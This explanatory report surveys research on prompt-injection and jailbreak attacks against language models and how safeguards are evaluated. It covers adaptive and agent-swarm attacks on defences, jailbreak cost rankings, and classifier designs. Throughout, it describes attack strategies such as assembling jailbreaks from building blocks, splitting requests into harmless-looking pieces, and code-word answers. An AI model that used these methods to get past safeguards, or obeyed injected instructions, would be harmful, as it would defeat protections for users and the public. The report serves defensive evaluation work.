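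Running a generic attack program is better than replaying a list of known attacks, but it can still miss the weakness. GCG, a popular gradient-based method, sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to refine about 20 tokens. Its output looks strange, so a defence that filters strange-looking text may block it and still fail against an attacker who writes normal sentences. The method also seems to be becoming less useful as a test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted it to assistants with tools, and later researchers cite this work as evidence that such methods are less effective on larger and newer models.

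In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) retested eight defences for AI agents, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and further training. Using attacks adapted to the defences, they got past each one more than half the time. One defence blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which catches the gibberish that GCG tends to produce. Against this filter, generic GCG text succeeded 24% of the time on one model and 22% on another. Text designed to pass the filter succeeded 76% and 61% of the time.

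Zhan and colleagues ran a small retest, using 100 test cases and two older models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and they tested only six of the eight defences on the second model. The attackers had full access to the models and the defences. They faced each defence alone, so a combination might have done better. But the retest compared generic and tailored attacks on the same model and defence, so it is good evidence of how much a generic attack can miss.

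Researchers who test their own defence have a conflict of interest. They know the design well enough to find its weaknesses, but finding them would make their paper less impressive. Nasr and colleagues still advise them to spend some time attacking the defence by hand, and to publish the code so that others can try.

Even a test described as "adaptive" can be weak. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for one who keeps refining the attack after seeing the results. A team can truthfully call its test adaptive when the attacker meets only one of these definitions. *AttriGuard* (2026) met both by giving the attacker a description of the defence and 200 tries per case, and it stated that budget.

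Other researchers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence, reports that an adaptive attack program made no progress against most of its models. The paper notes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claim to fixed attacks, so readers can tell which attackers remain untested.

The developers of the twelve defences do not seem to have published a direct rebuttal. Chen and colleagues revised their paper in September 2026 and describe Meta-SecAlign as an initial step rather than a solution. They say it is more secure than SecAlign against fixed attacks and GCG. Neither kind of attack resembles the search that beat the model 96% of the time, so their claim may be correct without answering the retest.

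Automated judges are another source of error. Many teams use a language model to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and Rando and colleagues warn that a defence may get a near-perfect score if its filter resembles the judge. The filter blocks the answers that the judge would have counted as harmful, and both miss the same harmful ones. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

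### Breakable, or worth breaking?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A company could reasonably object that this is the wrong question. If 95 of 100 would-be attackers give up after a few attempts to get past a filter, the company is much safer, but the filter still counts as a failure when a well-equipped research team gets past it.

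The team replies that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources, so that the test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. Cryptographers accept defences that rest only on the amount of computation needed to break them, but breaking a good cipher takes more computation than any existing computer can manage. In the team's view, a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary AI chips in 24 hours doesn't offer security of that kind.

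This standard is fair for judging a claim that a defence fully solves the problem, but it is too strict for a company choosing between imperfect products. The team partly concedes this by calling filters a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

The paper's data weaken the objection, however. The search could make 800 attempts but rarely needed that many. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13. With Spotlighting or Sandwiching it was 14, and one extra attempt would hardly deter anyone. It was 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, which makes the stronger defences look weaker than they were.

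Keeping the defence secret didn't help much either. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about the defence and 95% when it was given full details.

MELON did better in the contest. On one task with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of all submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. Both setups count as broken, but attackers needed many more attempts per success against the defended one. This didn't hold for every model, and with PromptGuard the attack success rate on one model rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. People probably put different amounts of effort into each challenge, so we can't tell from the contest how much a defence slows attackers down.

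The search also had advantages that an outsider emailing a stranger's assistant would lack. It generated separate text for each scenario and had access to the result of every attempt. In attacks on the filters, it also had access to their confidence scores.

Reporting results for several numbers of attempts would give both sides what they need. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded about 99% of the time with a hundred. The lower observed rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. Buyers can use the figure that best matches how persistent they expect attackers to be.

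### When AI systems run the tests

In 2025, the strongest tests needed experienced researchers or a crowd of contestants, but AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used 16 agents in eight teams. The agents tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutor. They shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and together could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

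The goals were deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but still obey an innocent-looking instruction from a stranger. The test isolates this obedience, so its success rates do not measure how often an attacker could cause real harm.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attack with 150 attempts, it never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test. Argon, attacking a copy of itself, succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 attempts and 34% with 320. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attacker could have reported perfect resistance. The 2025 retest used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its search attacks, so GPT-5 Mini's better results could partly reflect that attacker's limits.

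Kurakin and colleagues say that human testing may be nearing its limit, because attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure comes from replaying attacks that people had written for other models, which is close to a static test. It is little evidence of how often the same people could succeed if they adapted their attacks to the new models.

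The swarm also needed less help from the researchers as the attacking model improved. Giving it a collection of strategies that had worked in earlier runs raised a weaker attacker's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 9% to 27%, but Argon reached about 65% with or without the collection. Argon reached 95% when it started with an empty collection and could add its own discoveries.

Success at this task might also depend on general hacking skill. Argon was by far the best of five attacking models and also scored by far the highest on a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Among the other four, higher scores on that test didn't reliably go with better attacks, so the link could reflect only Argon's greater overall ability.

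Most of these tests ran with Google's external safeguards switched off, so they measured models rather than complete products. In a smaller test with the safeguards on, a different attacking model beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2. The attacker, the goals and the budget differed from the main test, so the lower rate doesn't show how much the safeguards helped.

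AI agents can also improve attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 existing gradient-based methods and let them write and test new versions. The best new method made Meta-SecAlign's larger model print a set phrase in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The new method needed full access to the model's weights, and getting a model to print a phrase is much easier than getting it to make a harmful tool call. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning methods that people had invented, and agents did much worse without that collection. The paper recommends making automated attacks of this kind the minimum standard for testing a defence.

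Agents have more trouble breaking published defences when the code is messier or less familiar. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether agents can break image defences without help, and *Claudini* reports that the best agents broke 21% of real research defences but 75% of versions written as hacking puzzles. A tester who relied only on agents might therefore mistake awkward code for a strong defence.

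People still have to decide what counts as success. During the attack on StruQ, the automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a tendency of language models but showed nothing useful about the defence, so somebody had to notice it and discard the result. Automation reduces the hours of expert work in a test, but a team that can't design the scoring may get many meaningless successes, or no successes at all.

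Developers can use the same automation to strengthen their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by competing against defending models. OpenAI then used the attacker to harden GPT-5.6. This avoids training on a fixed list of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues note that only training against freshly optimised attacks had produced meaningful robustness in image classifiers. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection but says that its attacker has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks for forbidden content. GPT-5.6 may also have learned to resist this attacker's methods specifically, so tests by an outside team using a different attacker would provide better evidence.

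## Measuring safeguards: the UK institute's method and a public ranking

A developer cannot tell from an attack success rate whether a model is safe enough to release. Customers can rarely use these rates to compare the safety of different companies' models either, because each company runs its own tests. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. The UK AI Security Institute has worked mainly on the release decision, while FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, has tried to compare the safety of different companies' models.

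### Five steps to a release decision

The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate safeguards against misuse in five steps.

1. State the requirement. A usage policy might say that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model. The developer turns this into a claim that a test could contradict, such as "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", and names the attackers it has in mind.
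2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, as refusal training does. Others keep attackers off the system altogether, for example by checking identities. A third group keeps the rest effective as attacks change, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks.
3. Gather evidence, which can come from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, on the whole system or on single parts. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
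4. Plan regular retests, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also offers developers a template of questions to answer. But the steps include no pass mark, so a developer could follow all five and still release a model that most attackers can jailbreak, as long as it had judged that level of protection sufficient. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* covers what developers should measure and what result should count as good enough for a given level of risk.

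### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which the institute wrote with outside researchers, offers one possible answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the example, an imaginary developer has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm than some threshold T.

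The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given time. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards. The testers earn large sums for getting past the safeguards, and they hold no shares in the company because owning shares might tempt them to fail.

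The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. During the main test, a tester who would have lost an account gets a time penalty instead. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts.

These times go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It calculates yearly risk as

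R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who attempt the attack each year, D is the damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The assistant affects only p. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and the safeguards add E(r) days of work to the first r requests. The novice then reaches the same chance of success as before, but later:

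p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In an invented example, ten novices a year attempt an attack. Each has a 2% chance of success if they finish the necessary work and no chance if they give up earlier. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 100 requests, or 20 days at five requests a day. The red team's results suggest that the safeguards would add 30 days.

| Situation | Days of work | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
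|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 0.08 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century, while the same assistant without safeguards adds 0.07. If the threshold is 0.02 additional attacks a year, the developer can release the assistant only with its safeguards.

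### The weakest assumption

The model's weakest assumption is that experts can estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will keep trying. If 20% rather than 10% of the novices in the example would persist for 50 days, the safeguarded assistant would add 0.03 attacks a year and exceed the threshold. More red-teaming wouldn't improve these estimates because it measures only the safeguards, and there are few records of people who considered such an attack and gave up.

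Clymer and colleagues list only "expert assessment" as evidence for these numbers. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model. A developer can choose pessimistic estimates, but overly pessimistic ones will cause false alarms in the evaluation and burden the company unnecessarily.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent of the others, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. If one person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, every novice could then skip the 30 days of additional work. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working after release, pays for reports of new jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

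Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, total failure of the safeguards to check whether a month is fast enough. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the novices still had a lot of work to do. That delay would not help against an attack that takes a few requests and a few days. They leave such attacks to future work.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute has measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is one input to this kind of model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies says the time grew from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some AI models over six months, a 42-fold increase. His team still broke every system it tested. Davies describes work on GPT-5 as recent, so the figures predate the models of 2026.

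The improvement was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies credits engineering work on safeguards for the gains.

Seven hours is still much less than the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues set as the minimum for a serious attempt at mass harm. In the example above, it would add less than a day to the novice's 20 days. A novice working alone would probably take much longer than Davies's team or never succeed, but one who found the jailbreak on a forum could use it immediately. The same test result could therefore mean a large delay or almost none, depending on whether jailbreaks spread.

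### FAR.AI's ranking

FAR.AI's method allows direct comparison between companies because it runs the same attacks on each model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. In June and July 2026, they ran all 1,500 against each company's leading model.

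The team used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and kept those that worked on at least half. The team called an attack universal if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in a domain.

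| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The two groups of attacks went through the same tests, so their success rates can be compared. The expert's attacks worked 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Someone trying combinations at random would need about 16 attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and about 56 for Gemini, while the expert would need one or two. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

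This is an unusually direct measurement of what expertise adds, though it comes from one person. The expert had to use 23 basic strategies about equally often and didn't tailor attacks to any model. The advantage came from knowing which other building blocks to add and which to leave out. This is practical knowledge of how models respond to prompts, and it doesn't require gradients or network security. The expert revealed few new weaknesses, because expert attacks did best in the same domains as random attacks. Against the two strongest models, expertise made no difference to the count.

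An automated grader decided which answers counted as harmful. When the team compared it with human judgments on 600 answers, the grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In biology, it missed a third of the harmful answers. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fall below the 75% bar.

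The grader may therefore partly explain why the team found no universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It probably isn't the only reason, because the same grader passed ten such jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 and may miss fewer when they work well. Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's errors don't affect the ranking, which is plausible given how far apart the models are.

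The ranking leaves out usefulness, because the team reports no test of harmless requests. When the researchers sent the harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without a jailbreak, its API blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. This shows that the filter is strict, but not whether it would let through a chemistry teacher's harmless question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can hinder legitimate users, and OpenAI lets them resend a blocked request to a less capable model.

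### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline result is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and 63 successes that are mostly variations on one idea are harder to find than 63 unrelated ones.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first success. They multiply the price of a query by the number of candidate attacks the attacker would have to try and the number of queries per candidate, then raise the estimate if the successful attacks are similar to each other. They assume the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and runs about 100 requests only on the promising ones.

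| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

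The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit for cases in which the team found nothing, so it can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol. When FAR.AI says the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold, it is comparing the $58 average with a limit from the second method. In the table, the limit is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok in the four domains where Grok failed, and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini. These gaps are still large, and the true gaps could be larger.

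The choice of method matters more when comparing domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the table cyber is the most expensive to jailbreak of the four domains where Grok failed.

The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. This overstates the result in the technical report. The $58 average includes any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

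All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The team also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone build a weapon.

### A minimal standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no attack that people can easily find or assemble from the listed building blocks reliably produces usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI chose this standard because some companies already meet it with publicly described methods, such as filtering requests and answers or monitoring the model's reasoning.

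FAR.AI writes that meeting its "Minimal Standard does not guarantee a secure model", because the standard leaves out many attacks, other kinds of harm and failures that don't involve misuse. Failing is more informative than passing, since it means that someone can break the model with methods that competitors already stop. A government buyer could use the standard to rule out the weakest products, but not to certify that the rest are secure.

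The first version covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks beat most of the academic defences they retested.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report so that they could fix the weaknesses. This is responsible, but it also lets the companies train on these particular attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the standard, and future results will be more informative if it withholds some new attacks from the companies.

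### What no successes in 1,000 trials can show

None of the 1,000 random attacks produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all possible combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. With 95% confidence, then, no more than about 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would work. (A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

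With a limit of 0.3%, there could be anywhere from zero to 300,000 working jailbreaks among the 100 million combinations. The 500 expert attacks can't lower that limit in the same way, because one person chose them and they weren't a random sample.

As with the 10,000 hostile emails, the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.3% per attempt, it is about 26%. Real attempts often share the same ideas and fail for the same reason, so the true figure is usually lower.

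In FAR.AI's control test, simply repeating a harmful request without a jailbreak was sometimes enough to get harmful help. The team sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave such help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, including seven of the 36 technical ones about radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

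An attack is easier to stop when it needs many successful steps in a row. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so a trick that works once is of little use. If each exchange had a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards and a single block ended the attempt, only 0.6% of attacks would get through 100 exchanges. An attacker who can rephrase a blocked request and continue would do much better. A universal jailbreak removes most of the difficulty, so OpenAI concentrates on those.

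Neither calculation covers an attacker with a new method. The 0.3% limit applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks, so a technique that isn't among them could not have been drawn. A million more random trials would lower the limit to 0.0003% but still wouldn't test that technique. The 63% figure has the same weakness because it assumes the 1%, and a new method could succeed on its first attempt. New methods can only be found by having capable people look for them.

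### GPT-5.6 Sol under two tests

The UK institute did look for new methods against GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to OpenAI, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the system card came out on 9 July 2026. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable.

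FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of 13 July and found nothing. Both results can be correct because almost every test condition differed. FAR.AI used the model as an ordinary customer would. The institute's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They could also adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's were fixed in advance.

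The timing differed too. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. But the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Nobody has published a test that changes one condition at a time, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from access, skill or later fixes.

OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, gave a more favorable result. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. Without any blocking, the same jailbreak succeeded on 83%, so the safeguards made a large difference. But the 0% applies to a single attack that OpenAI already knew about, and the institute was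 finding others within hours.

The result was similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

### Four meanings of "universal"

Reports that a model has "no universal jailbreak" are also hard to compare because testers use the term differently:

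- Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that can turn any question into a prompt and get the same answer as someone with unrestricted access.
- Davies means a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information through a process that takes many exchanges.
- Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.
- OpenAI means an attack that works on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each. As a first check, its outside testers needed forbidden answers on "multiple examples", and OpenAI then tried the attack on longer tasks.

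An attack that works on 60% of requests could pass OpenAI's first check, but it would fail FAR.AI's test and would not meet Clymer and colleagues' definition. It could still be very useful to an attacker, who can rephrase the requests that fail. Under a strict definition, each reported jailbreak is more serious, but a developer can more easily report that there are none. A developer who reports zero should therefore also publish the success rate of the best attack that did not meet the definition.

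### What a conditional report must state

The table below lists what a conditional report should state and applies each item to the two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The details of the second test come from what OpenAI published, and the institute may have recorded more.

| Item | Timm and colleagues | UK institute, as described by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Outside nonprofit | Government body working with OpenAI |
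| Harm to prevent | Usable help with five kinds of weapon or attack | Cyber misuse, including long tasks |
| System and date | Public API, week of 13 July 2026 | Several rounds before 9 July 2026, with changes between them |
| Attacker's access | Same as a customer's | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and live classifier labels |
| Choice of attacks | Fixed in advance, from 67 building blocks | Developed by the testers during the test |
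| Effort | 1,500 attacks | Often hours per jailbreak, total not given |
| Bar for "universal" | 75% of the requests in a domain | Not given |
| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Uncertainty | At most about 0.3% of similar random attacks would work | Similar jailbreaks expected in further tests |
| Grading errors | 23.6% of harmful answers missed, in a check on other models | Not given |
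| Harmless requests blocked | Not given | Not given |
| Next test | Leaderboard updates with major releases | More testing planned, no date given |

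## Claude Fable 5: a safeguard claim tested in public

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models three days after launch. The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards on one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had said at launch that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's narrower finding didn't contradict that claim. Whether the finding was serious depends partly on what classifiers can do, and Anthropic had been testing them in public since early 2025.

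### How a safeguard classifier works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method behind Anthropic's safeguards. It starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns these lists into a working filter in four steps:

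1. A language model with no refusal training writes thousands of requests and answers on both sides of the line.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks.
3. Engineers train two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it.
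4. Engineers choose a threshold for each classifier. If the score for a request or answer goes above the threshold, the system blocks it.

The second classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer appear word by word. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

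### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about one in 102 blocked requests is harmful, even though both error rates are 1%, because harmful requests are so rare. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could flag no more than about 0.01% of harmless requests.

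Developers can make a filter stricter by lowering its threshold. If a lower threshold caught all 100 harmful requests but flagged 3% of the harmless ones, it would stop one more harmful request and about 20,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the extra request would have helped someone attack a power grid, but not if it would only have produced a rude poem.

Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this deliberate strictness a "safety margin". The classifier blocks some requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This also makes jailbreaks harder, because a harmful request disguised to look merely doubtful is still blocked.

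The other way to reduce mistakes is to build a better classifier. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, after which biology questions triggered it about 85% less often. Anthropic said the new version would still generally catch harmful and doubtful requests, but gave no figure for how many it missed.

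### The tests of 2025

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by an early version of these classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, and at least 3,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

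But this early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it very hard to sell. The team then built a second version with a new constitution covering chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of attacks that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

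No human red team attacked this second version, so the thousands of hours of testing and the low false-positive rate apply to different systems. The paper discloses this, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that both apply to the same system.

The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some worded their questions so vaguely that they were no longer requesting anything dangerous, and others got answers that scored points just by being very long. One apparent universal jailbreak was an ordinary software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A good web developer could have found and fixed it without knowing how to train a classifier.

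In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, and a participant found a universal jailbreak, with more to follow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid testers later found four jailbreaks for a system of the same design. Each one got the system to answer all eight questions in a new test with at least half the normal detail. By the testers' own estimates, the jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find.

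### How the method changed

In the older design, one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. Attackers learned to exploit this by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Such attacks also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

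The team made three changes, one after another. These included an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together, and a two-stage system, which saves money by having a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier.

The newest version replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. If ψ is the list of those numbers at some token, the probe estimates the chance of harm as σ(W·ψ + b), where W and b are weights learned in training and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds almost no computation. It also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining the two works better than combining two separate classifiers. This partly answers the worry that layered safeguards fail together.

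In the table below, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the normal detail.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Running cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
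| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The paper also compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in the paper's own measurements the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% rate is still low, at about 500 requests in a million.

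According to a footnote, participants in the bounty programme, which pays for reported jailbreaks, had found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme then found one, although it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with its safeguards against hacking lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers covering hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through its answers. When a classifier triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. This makes false positives less annoying than they would be if the model refused to answer.

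Anthropic made a limited claim about jailbreaks. It said a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organisations had also failed to find one "so far" on long hacking tasks, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic added that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find. One unnamed outside partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, whether or not it used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

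The claim depends mostly on what "universal" means. Testers define it differently, and in its footnote, Anthropic counts a method as universal only if it lets the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The claim would still be true if somebody found a reliable way to get help with one kind of hacking task.

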